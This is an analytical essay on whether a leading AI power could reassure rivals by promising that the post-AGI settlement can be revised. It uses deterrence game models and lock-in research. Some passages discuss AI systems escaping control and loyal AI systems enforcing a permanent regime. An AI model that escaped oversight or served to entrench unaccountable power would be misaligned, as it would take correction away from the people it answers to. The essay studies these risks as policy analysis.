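# Reversibility guarantees as a way to lower the stakes of AI leadership

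## What a reversibility guarantee is and why rivals fear a permanent loss

A reversibility guarantee is an enforceable promise that the political order that follows the arrival of advanced AI can later be revised. A country or company with a long lead in AI would make the promise, and the states that fear the result would have to decide whether to believe it. The idea draws on the study of how states avoid war when power shifts between them, and on a newer literature about whether AI could make a political order permanent. Few writers have combined the two, and most of the relevant arguments come from work on other subjects.

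Suppose American companies are a few months away from AI systems that outperform people at almost all cognitive work, and Chinese companies are years away. Beijing has to decide whether to accept that. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that China would expect near-total disempowerment, because either the Communist Party would fall or the country would stop being a great power. A lead of only a week would be too small to have this effect. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, thinks Washington could be just as afraid of subjugation by a China that got there first. A government that expects such an outcome has reasons to race, to sabotage its rival's laboratories, or to start a preventive war, which means attacking now to stop the rival from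 becoming too strong later.

States have lost wars and provinces and recovered within a generation or two. Rivals fear that losing the lead in AI would allow no recovery, and a reversibility guarantee addresses this part of their fear.

### The basic terms

The leader is the state, coalition or company ahead in advanced AI, and the rival is a state that fears the result. The settlement is the arrangement of power, rights and resources that follows.

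The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. Patell and Guest (2026) use it in *Demonstrating Restraint* to mean the ability to get one's preferred outcome across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A temporary monopoly, like the American one on nuclear weapons until 1949, does not qualify.

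A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest when the time comes, or because breaking it will be impossible. A leader's promise can be sincere today and still not be credible if the leader's interests will change once it has the power.

Lock-in is harder to define. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), applied the term to key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), avoid that wording because whether a change is possible depends on who would be making it. They define lock-in as the moment when real uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run gives way to far fewer outcomes with any serious probability. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives another reason not to define lock-in by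 impossibility, which is that rulers might be able to change an order at any time but never do so.

Lock-in here means that some feature of the world, such as who rules or which values prevail, has become unchangeable for a very long time. A guarantee against lock-in has to specify who must keep the power to change that feature, because if only the leader can revise a settlement, the rival has no way to undo it.

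### How AI could make a political order permanent

History gives little reason to expect any regime to be permanent. Hitler said his Reich would last a thousand years, for example, and it lasted twelve. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would remove most of the reasons why regimes end. Their claim is about what would be feasible, and they say much less about whether anyone would use AGI this way.

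Founders who wanted an order to outlast them have had to write their rules down, but a text preserves little of their thinking. Nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a dilemma created by new technology. A digital mind could preserve far more. Founders could spend months explaining to an AI system what they meant and how their rules apply in odd cases, or perhaps leave behind working emulations of their own brains.

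Such a record would not have to decay either. If an institution keeps many copies, the chance that random damage corrupts a majority of them falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Repetition also protects computation. For a task of *w* operations, the hardware needed to hold the error rate constant grows in proportion to log *w*, so the total work grows as *w* log *w* instead of *w*, which is manageable even when *w* is enormous. Keeping copies in many places protects the record from earthquakes and fires. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy it.

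Perfect storage does not settle what an old rule means in a new world, and an AI system's goals may shift as it learns on the job. So when a hard case comes up, the institution goes back to the original stored mind, starts a fresh copy, briefs it and asks for a ruling. Forethought compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. The institution can also start several copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and compare their answers. Less-informed copies can check better-informed ones for signs of drift, and the institution can periodically reset the systems that do routine work to a tested state. An institution that feared drift above all else could even forbid the kinds of inquiry that might cause it, including philosophy.

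Every regime so far has depended on soldiers, officials and engineers to enforce its rule, and any of them could refuse. If loyal AI systems did all of that work, mutinies and general strikes would no longer threaten the regime. It could also afford to watch everyone else closely. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, it cost about $10 an hour in 2022 to rent eight chips that together probably had at least the computing power of a human brain, and the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade.

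Death and succession would also matter less, because AI systems do not age. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Forethought asks the reader to imagine Stalin in the 1950s with the means to copy himself into every seat on the Politburo and every post in the army. It is less clear how much death has limited dictators' rule in the past. Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Revolt and foreign intervention have probably limited dictators more, and the threat of foreign intervention disappears only if no outside power of comparable strength remains.

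None of this has to be in place on the first day. A government that can secure itself for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty, a process that Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity". This makes a guarantee harder to draft, because there may be no visible date on which the settlement becomes irreversible.

The argument rests on several assumptions besides the existence of AGI. Developers must learn to give AI systems goals reliably, which they cannot yet do. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version of that problem would be enough, since human-level systems suffice and a dominant institution could ban competing ones and take its time. The institution must also start with uncontested military and economic dominance, and somebody must want permanence enough to commit the necessary resources. The three researchers are confident that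 goals can be stored and outsiders kept out, but less confident that the systems' motives can be kept stable. They put the probability that a society stable for a trillion years is feasible at 20% or more. A rival's fear doesn't depend on stability for that long. A settlement that lasts a century is permanent enough for everyone who has to decide whether to accept it, and it requires much less capable technology.

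AI systems that could lock in a settlement could also preserve and enforce a procedure for reopening it. *AGI and Lock-in* lists democratic decision-making among the goals that could be stored indefinitely, and it notes that a dominant institution could prevent revolutions while still letting the population change the system by voting.

### Whether anyone could get that far ahead

All of this assumes a dominant power, but many specialists doubt that AI would produce one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief they doubt, which is that past some point a leader could hold or widen its lead forever, and that cyberattacks might disable the other side's means of retaliation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, argue that the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring" first-mover advantage is what drives an all-out race.

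Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to turning a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, explain that a state which can still retaliate after a nuclear attack limits what anyone else can do to it. To remove that limit with a first strike, an attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and silo at once, without a rehearsal, and a single missed submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. An article in Lawfare adds that American nuclear weapons are not networked, so hackers cannot reach them directly, though they might reach the systems that transmit launch orders. The outcome also depends on how advanced the opponent's AI is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has only today's systems but not one that is slightly behind.

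Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that cost has limited missile defence more than physics has. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI does most of the leader's engineering and the interceptor's cost falls to $100,000, while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the advantage shifts to the leader. That example assumes a hundredfold fall in cost, but Pimpale suggests that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile.

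The sceptics seem to have the stronger case as long as other states have time to hide and harden their forces. Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that a jump in AI capabilities over weeks or months could leave those states too little time to do so.

A rival may fear a permanent loss even if a decisive advantage is impossible. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is attainable, but point out that the perception of one could be enough to provoke a preventive attack. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* describes such attacks as unlikely, but only to the extent that policymakers share its view that AGI brings no easy victories. Deterrence also has limits. It works best for protecting territory and a regime's survival, where a threat to escalate is believable. A threat of nuclear war is much less believable as a response to being slowly outgrown.

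### Sharing benefits, leaving others alone, and letting the settlement be reopened

A leader that wants to reassure a rival could promise to share the proceeds of AI. O'Keefe's 2024 "Chips for Peace" proposal, modelled on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", includes such a promise. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes it as a plan in which participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits broadly, and together withhold essential inputs from states that stay out.

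Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a policy of not threatening the survival of other states, even with AI that would make it easy. They call what the leader gives up "trampling".

A reversibility guarantee is a promise that the rules of a settlement will give parties who come to dislike it a working way to reopen and change it. A leader can be generous and peaceful and still refuse to give them this option.

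MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, warn that whoever first seizes resources beyond Earth could come to dominate everyone else without military action and without making anyone poorer in absolute terms. Nearly all of the Sun's output is among those resources, because Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of it. For example, a leader could send its rival new medicines and a large yearly payment, and never invade, while its robots build an industry in space. The rival would keep its government and its army. The paper cites Russia as a precedent. Russia's territory grew fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and the country owes much of its present power to that land.

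A step from *AGI and Lock-in* extends this example. The leader writes its title to these resources into a charter and has AI systems enforce the charter indefinitely. Forty years later, the rival's citizens are richer than ever. Their government proposes a different division of the resources, but no body has the authority to consider it, and the AI systems follow only the charter. The leader has kept its promises on benefits and on force, but the rival has no way to change the settlement.

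The promises partly depend on one another. Reversibility is worth very little without restraint, because a destroyed state cannot reverse anything. Restraint is easier to rely on while positions can still change. Patell and Guest observe that a rival that expects to catch up needs the leader's restraint to last only until it does. Under lock-in, that restraint would have to last forever.

Whether a reversibility guarantee is worth offering depends on whether it would calm a rival that fully believed it, and on what could make a rival believe it. Even a rival that believed it might not be calmed, because a right to revise the settlement later would not protect it from an invasion or a few bad decades in the meantime. A rival may also doubt the guarantee because the leader may by then be too strong to care about any penalty for breaking its word. Finnveden and colleagues suggest, speculatively,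 that parties who disagree could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise between them. Patell and Guest, writing about restraint, consider credibility difficult to achieve when one state is certain to gain overwhelming power alone, and more feasible when its rivals are unsure how much power it will have or what it wants to do with it.

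## How much of a rival's fear a guarantee could remove

Most political defeats do not end in violence, partly because the losers expect another chance. The political scientist Adam Przeworski built a theory of democracy on this point in *Democracy and the Market* (1991). He describes democracy as a system in which parties lose elections, and he asks why the losers comply when some of them, such as a party with allies in the army, could try to overturn the result. He argues that each losing party weighs accepting defeat and competing again under the same rules against trying to subvert those rules and risking a fight. It complies if its chance of winning later is good enough.

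Przeworski argues that institutions must give every important group a chance to win from time to time and must also make losing better than whatever would follow if the system broke down. He does not think the hope of a later victory is enough by itself. For example, it would not reassure a party whose leaders expect to be shot before the next election.

G. John Ikenberry applies similar reasoning to states in *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements that followed the great wars of the past two centuries. A state that has just won such a war could dominate the others or abandon them. Ikenberry argues that it sometimes does better by joining institutions that limit what it gains from winning. Weaker states then have less reason to resist, because their losses are limited and may be temporary. The leading state gets an order that can outlast the peak of its power. His main example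 is the American-led order after 1945, in which the United States tied itself to its allies through NATO and economic institutions.

No court can enforce such an arrangement between states, but the election losers in Przeworski's theory do not depend on a court either, since a government that controls the army could ignore a judge. The government holds the next election because the opposition could otherwise strike, riot or rebel. The theory therefore applies only if the loser can still hurt the winner. It fits reasonably well when a leader is far ahead in AI but still vulnerable to nuclear retaliation, but not when the leader has a decisive strategic advantage, which is the case rivals fear most.

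Ikenberry's argument has a similar gap. He says leading states limit themselves partly because they expect their power to decline, but a leader that expects AI to keep it on top forever would lack that reason. The Soviet Union also stayed outside the Western order of 1945, and many of the governments that accepted American leadership feared Moscow more than Washington. That order is good evidence that self-limitation can reassure allies, but much weaker evidence that it can reassure adversaries.

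### The rival's threshold

Patell and Guest model the rival's decision as a short game. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival cannot see which. After the leader signals restraint, the rival chooses between preventive war and waiting. In a war, each side loses *c*. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage. The rival then loses nothing if the leader leaves it alone, or *V* if the leader exploits the advantage. They assume that *V* is larger than *c*, since otherwise the rival would never fight.

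Suppose that a restrained leader may turn aggressive after the rival has made its choice, with probability *p*. Waiting then gives the rival an expected loss of *p* × *V*, while war gives it a certain loss of *c*. The rival holds back only if *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*. If domination would be five times as bad as war, the rival attacks once it puts the chance of an aggressive turn above 20%.

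Keeping *p* low is difficult because a state's character, or type, can change as new people take office or those already in office change their aims. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem, because standard models of signalling assume that a state's type stays fixed. A rival may also expect power itself to corrupt, making American preferences more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so even a long record of moderation is weak evidence of how officials would use it.

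A rival has reasons to keep its estimate of *p* below certainty. IAPS points out that even if a decisive advantage made victory almost certain, a confrontation with China could divert resources from explosive economic growth, sacrifice gains from trade, and put American cities at risk if some Chinese warheads survived.

*V* is a single number in this game. Splitting it, a step that Patell and Guest do not take, makes it possible to see what a reversibility guarantee would add. Let *T* be the temporary part of the loss, which the rival suffers even if it later gets the settlement reopened. Let *P* be the permanent part, which it suffers only if reversal never comes, and let *q* be the rival's belief, between 0 and 1, that reversal will come. The expected loss from domination is then

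*V* = *T* + (1 − *q*)*P*.

The table assumes that war would mean a loss of 20 and that domination would mean a loss of 100 if it lasted forever. It gives the highest *p* at which the rival still holds back. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Belief in reversal (*q*) | Mostly permanent loss (*T* = 30, *P* = 70) | Mostly immediate loss (*T* = 90, *P* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
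| 1 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

Full belief in the guarantee more than triples the risk that the rival will tolerate when most of the loss is permanent, but hardly changes it when most of the loss is immediate. A regime that expects the leader to overthrow it at once belongs in the right-hand column. Its country might recover forty years later, but by then the regime's members would be dead or in exile.

A guarantee that rivals only half believe gives them less than half the reassurance of one they fully believe. In the left-hand column, going from no belief to half-belief raises the limit by 0.11, and going from half-belief to full belief raises it by another 0.36. A guarantee is therefore likely to have modest results until rivals believe it quite firmly.

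*q* is also easy to overestimate. In this game the leader dominates the rival only if the leader has turned aggressive, so *q* is the chance that an aggressive leader's domination would be reversed, and such a leader may have strong reasons to break the promise. A promise that only a well-meaning leader would keep leaves *q* at zero. However, a strong guarantee might also lower *p*, because a leader that could not keep control would be less tempted to seize it.

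The same thresholds also correspond to periods of time. Suppose the chance of an aggressive turn is 5% each year. The cumulative chance passes 0.20 in the fifth year, 0.31 in the eighth and 0.67 in the twenty-second. A rival that expected to catch up within seven years could wait if it half believed the guarantee, but not if it disbelieved it entirely.

Hostile acts short of war are harder to prevent. IAPS thinks China might take actions ranging from cyberattacks on data centres, through covert sabotage and the assassination of researchers, to missile strikes and nuclear detonations. If the rival expects to lose only 5 instead of 20 from a covert operation, the limits in the left-hand column fall to 0.05, 0.08 and 0.17. So a guarantee good enough to prevent missile strikes might do little to stop hacking.

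### What lower enmity does to safety

A rival that decides not to attack can still race, and racing tempts developers to skip precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this temptation with a quantity called enmity.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team values a rival's success as much as its own when *e* = 0 and considers it as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

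Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), and they choose complete safety if μ is at least *en*. With two teams and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75% at *e* = 1, 50% at *e* = 0.5 and zero at *e* = 0.25.

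Good intelligence about the other side increases the danger. When every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and it chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the next team divided by the level of enmity, *e*, up to the maximum of 1. When the lead is small, halving enmity therefore doubles the winner's safety level. For the same two teams, the chance of disaster is now 83%, 67% and 42% at the three levels of enmity. Armstrong and colleagues find that lower enmity reduces the danger whatever the teams know.

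They propose building trust, sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. They do not discuss reversibility, but the *T* and *P* figures can easily be applied to it if permanent domination is treated as being as bad as a disaster. If most of the loss is permanent, *e* falls from 1 to 0.65 when the guarantee is half believed and to 0.30 when it is fully believed. For two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, the chance of disaster drops from 75% to 62% with half belief and 17% with full belief. If most of the loss is immediate, full belief lowers the chance only to 72%.

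All teams in the model share the same *e*, but a promise from the leader lowers only the rival's. The leader may be just as afraid of losing. A guarantee would do more for safety if both sides promised to leave the settlement open if they won.

Enmity may also be higher than the model allows. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than three chances in a million of igniting the atmosphere. An official who prefers death to defeat has an *e* above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

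Whether a guarantee could stop the race, instead of just making it safer, depends on what each side would do if the other held back. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* is named after a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. A guarantee reduces the harm to a side that holds back while its rival races. That may be enough to stop the race in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma each side would still gain by racing against a rival that held back, unless the guarantee also reduced the gains from winning.

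### What governments fear

There is little public evidence on how much of a real government's fear belongs in *P*. Governments rarely publish their worst fears about a rival, so much of the evidence comes from analysts who work out what a government in that position ought to think.

American statements give rivals plenty of reason to fear a permanent loss. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". According to Katzke and Futerman, Amodei has also argued that democracies should use AI to achieve military superiority, leading to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so leaders in Moscow or Beijing would hear that phrase differently. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of months could be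 decisive, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

None of these statements was official policy. Katzke and Futerman noted in December 2024 that the dominant view in American politics still favoured a general technological lead rather than a race to superintelligence. Foreign governments may not make that distinction. Patell and Guest cite research by W. Xiao on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system. Xiao found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power.

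Chinese official writing puts more weight on interference and exclusion. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, opposes using AI to meddle in other countries' internal affairs and social systems. It also opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI. A government could have all these concerns without believing that anyone's lead would be permanent.

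Chinese strategists also have a military concern. According to Katzke and Futerman, they emphasise "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other even though their arsenals are unequal. An AI system that could find China's missiles would destroy this stability. The leader could immediately coerce China, years before anyone knew whether the new order was permanent.

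It could coerce China even without such a breakthrough. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which leaves it in place. A cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's critical infrastructure would be enough for subnuclear dominance. A reversibility guarantee would offer some comfort if the rival could later undo a concession extracted this way, such as a border change or an unfavourable trade treaty, but it would do nothing about deaths or destruction in the meantime.

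The fear of regime loss is harder for a reversibility guarantee to remove. IAPS expects China to distrust American promises because the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged its core interests. The Communist Party might see a guarantee that lets the Chinese people choose a different government in thirty years as a threat. Even a guarantee that allowed the Party to return to power would have to preserve it as an organisation until it could do so. Protection against overthrow therefore has to come from a promise not to attempt it.

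The Party might also stay in charge of a China that was no longer a great power. A right to reopen the settlement could restore a seat on a council or a share of resources, but it could not by itself restore China's relative strength if the American economy had grown a hundredfold in the meantime. A guarantee would undo more of this loss if it covered the sources of power as well as the rules.

Accidents are different because the danger does not come from the leader's intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja think even a country's allies would have good reason to worry if it left AI research entirely to AI systems, because those systems might escape control. IAPS notes that an American system that escaped control would be no better for China than American domination. No promise from Washington would bind such a system, so a guarantee could reduce this fear only indirectly, by weakening the incentive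 to race.

Beijing may not feel all of these fears fully. According to IAPS, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. But Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's strategic importance as American ones.

### How likely a preventive attack is

Specialists disagree widely about whether any of this would lead to war. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at one extreme, as those who consider preventive conflict most likely, and a group led by the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette at the other. Burdette's group wrote in the title of its 2025 article that AI probably won't cause the next big war.

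Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the major powers are already close to a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction, in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They cite precedents for drastic thinking. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so these are also cases of great powers accepting a change they had dreaded, though a Soviet or Chinese bomb threatened the United States with the loss of an advantage rather than subjugation.

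*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that states would attack. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. According to the paper, a similar gamble is especially likely if a rival's best systems are visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI.

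A rival's leaders might also wait because no single event is a clear reason to act. IAPS observes that the AI leader could expand its computing capacity and training runs in small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. A rival that expects to copy or steal the leader's systems has another reason to wait. But Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader or stealing its best models.

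Oscar Delaney, who wrote the IAPS analysis, estimates a 70% chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally. If China did expect this, he estimates a 60% chance that it would delay American AI development by six months or more through sabotage or attack. Multiplying the two gives 42%, but that figure includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage, and he thinks the likelihood falls sharply as the methods become more violent.

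Fear may not be the only motive for war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash also ask whether states might fight to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves. A reversibility guarantee is meant to reduce fear, so it would do little to restrain an ambitious state beyond making conquest less valuable.

### Whether partial reassurance is enough

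Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them, and that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. They propose relying instead on threats of sabotage, which they expect to lead eventually to inspections and enforceable agreements. Their argument applies at least as strongly to a promise of reversibility, because the leader would have to honour it later, when its rivals had even less power to object.

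Patell and Guest reply that a rival does not need complete trust. The rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible at all, whether the United States will get one, and whether Washington would use it to destroy other states. A modest increase in trust could then be enough to keep the rival from attacking.

The earlier figures can illustrate their reply. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would then get it, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it aggressively. Multiplied together, these give a 24% chance of aggressive use, slightly above the 20% at which China would attack without a guarantee. If most of the feared loss is permanent, a guarantee that China considers only 25% likely to work raises that threshold just past 24%, and China holds back. If most of the loss is immediate, the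 threshold never rises above 22%, so no reversibility guarantee would be enough. The United States would have to make its restraint more believable, which would lower the 80% estimate, or make attacking worse for China.

Reassurance and deterrence can therefore support each other. In the game, doubling *c* raises the tolerable *p* as much as halving *V* does. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller's list of ways to avert attacks on AI projects includes protecting facilities, threatening retaliation, and reassuring a rival with measures such as transparency and shared technology. Mazarr favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war, and Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry harder to disrupt.

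Uncertainty also creates risks. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, regards a long period of ambiguity before AGI as the main danger, because states that cannot judge each other's progress are prone to miscalculate. Miles Brundage warns in his chapter that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent, and this belief could be mistaken. Ambiguity helps the leader only while it leads rivals to doubt the threat, and it could instead lead them to exaggerate it.

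The guarantee's effect may also disappear when reassurance matters most. If a rival became certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States was about to have it, the 24% in the example would rise to 80%, above the 67% that the rival would tolerate even if it fully believed the guarantee of reversal. By then, only a change in the leader's expected conduct or in what the rival would lose by attacking could hold the rival back.

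## Deciding which choices must stay open, and what keeping them open is worth

No leader could promise that every part of a settlement will stay reversible. Governments build dams, admit immigrants and launch satellites, and nobody can exactly restore what was there before. A guarantee therefore has to name the choices it covers. It does the most good where a rival would otherwise face a permanent loss, because the fear of permanent loss is the fear it can reduce.

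### What the law allows and what people can undo

The legal power to change a rule may be worth little in practice. Any parliament could replace plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority. Researchers have favoured other methods for decades, but Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) reports that hardly any major institution has acted on their findings, because a new voting system changes who holds power. A legal right can also disappear in practice. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming the Moon, yet Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2025) describes serious concern that the first nation to get there could keep others out.

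Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and whether anything could replace what people have lost. Those drafting a guarantee have to answer these questions from the rival's point of view. If moving a border back would cost more than the rival's annual budget, only the leader can afford it. A rival might accept money for a lost mine but not for its capital city. For each choice, the drafters should state who may start a revision, who pays for it, how long it may take, and what counts as putting things right.

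### Steps that are hard to undo

*Persistent Path-Dependence*, the Forethought essay that describes lock-in escape velocity, identifies six developments that could fix the course of the future: AI-enforced institutions, concentrated power, space settlement, very long-lived rulers, the design of new beings, and the ability to edit one's own mind. It doesn't discuss guarantees between rivals, but each development suggests something a guarantee would have to forbid, delay or record. A general moratorium on irreversible acts would cover all six, but would require rivals to give up much more.

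An AI system that enforces a constitution is hard to remove because it controls the force that anyone would need to remove it. In Forethought's version, every military and police robot obeys the constitution, and the system watches for attempts to build robots that do not. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty this way if each could verify that the other's military and police systems would obey it. A rival might welcome such a treaty if it could be amended, but without amendment it would be trapped. So a guarantee would have to require every enforcing system to have an amendment procedure or an expiry date. Both sides would also need a record of the system's exact instructions, made before it took command of anything.

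Goldstein and Salib see no clear reason why bargainers would prefer a deal that AI enforces forever. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), which defends markets and democracy as the best institutions for the far future, they point out that contracts, elections and legislation already let people bind themselves for different lengths of time. This is a fair point about parties who can refuse a deal, but a leader with a decisive strategic advantage would not need the rival's agreement.

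A world dictator could always decide to give up power, but Forethought worries that such a ruler would have little reason to reconsider, with no competing states and no need to answer critics. Power could also begin to concentrate long before anyone calls the result a government. Whoever builds superintelligence must decide whose orders it follows, and the obvious answer is the project's own board. Forethought thinks such a board could grow into something like a world government. A guarantee would have to require the chain of command to be put on record before the system becomes powerful, and forbid the leader from placing all its armed forces and AI suppliers under a single command.

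Weaker states have always been able to hope that a hostile ruler will die, and very long-lived rulers would take away that hope. Such rulers would also have more to gain from staying in office. Forethought observes that they would enjoy the benefits for much longer and could ask superintelligent advisers how to keep them. A guarantee could hardly forbid long life, but it could forbid indefinite tenure. To do so, it would have to count every copy of a person, and every AI trained to imitate that person, as the same officeholder. Inspectors would need a register of such copies.

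The ability to design new beings threatens any guarantee that relies on a vote. Forethought expects the vast majority of future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. A regime could then design its whole population to support it sincerely. Goldstein and Salib describe a cruder version of the problem, in which whoever buys the most computing power can create the most voters. They suggest denying the vote to AI systems that merely do the bidding of a human, capping the AI share of the total vote, limiting AI reproduction, or requiring random variation in new systems' political views. The simplest safeguard for a guarantee may be to specify at signing who can vote, and to add new kinds of voter only if both parties agree.

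Mistakes here are especially hard to correct, because beings with rights cannot simply be removed. If AI systems have moral status, deleting a billion of them to restore the old balance of votes would be mass killing. Taking away their votes would wrong them too, even if granting those votes had been a mistake. A later government can still change the rule for creating more. The difficulty of undoing these steps is a reason to delay creating AI systems on a large scale, and giving them political rights, until the parties have agreed on terms.

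Delay can also do moral harm, however. If digital beings can suffer and the law treats them as property for thirty years, they are harmed to keep everyone else's options open. Meanwhile, their owners may get used to benefiting from the arrangement. Forethought distinguishes welfare rights, such as a right not to suffer, from economic and political rights, and warns that granting too many rights too early could make it harder to keep AI under control. A guarantee could protect digital beings' welfare immediately and leave voting and property rights for later.

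Self-modification raises a similar problem within a single mind. Forethought imagines a zealot who makes himself certain of his beliefs whatever the evidence, and a partisan who proves his loyalty by making it irrevocable. Afterwards, the only person entitled to reverse the change no longer wants to. A digital person could store an earlier version, but restoring it over the present version's objections would be another way of removing somebody. A guarantee could reasonably forbid anyone who holds office under the settlement, or sits on a body that can revise it, from making such changes. Extending the ban to all citizens would protect future votes better but greatly restrict personal freedom.

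### Space resources

A temporary lead could most easily become permanent in space, since a country whose robots collected even a small part of the sunlight that misses Earth could outgrow every economy on the planet. Taking space resources could create dominance if the race for them is winner-takes-all. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* gives the example of a country with 60% of world output that takes more than 90% of the solar system's resources. If the race is not winner-takes-all, taking those resources could make existing dominance permanent but could not create it.

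In a podcast that Forethought released in November 2026, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They also consider whether the United States could use that lead to lock rivals out of space, and how rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to break nuclear deterrence from space but hold back from using it. A rival that did not trust the United States to hold back would have a reason to strike early.

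Claims beyond the solar system could be even harder to undo. Forethought estimates that the energy the Sun emits in minutes or hours could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets it first can keep it. Allocating star systems by "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, while auctioning them would favour whoever was richest.

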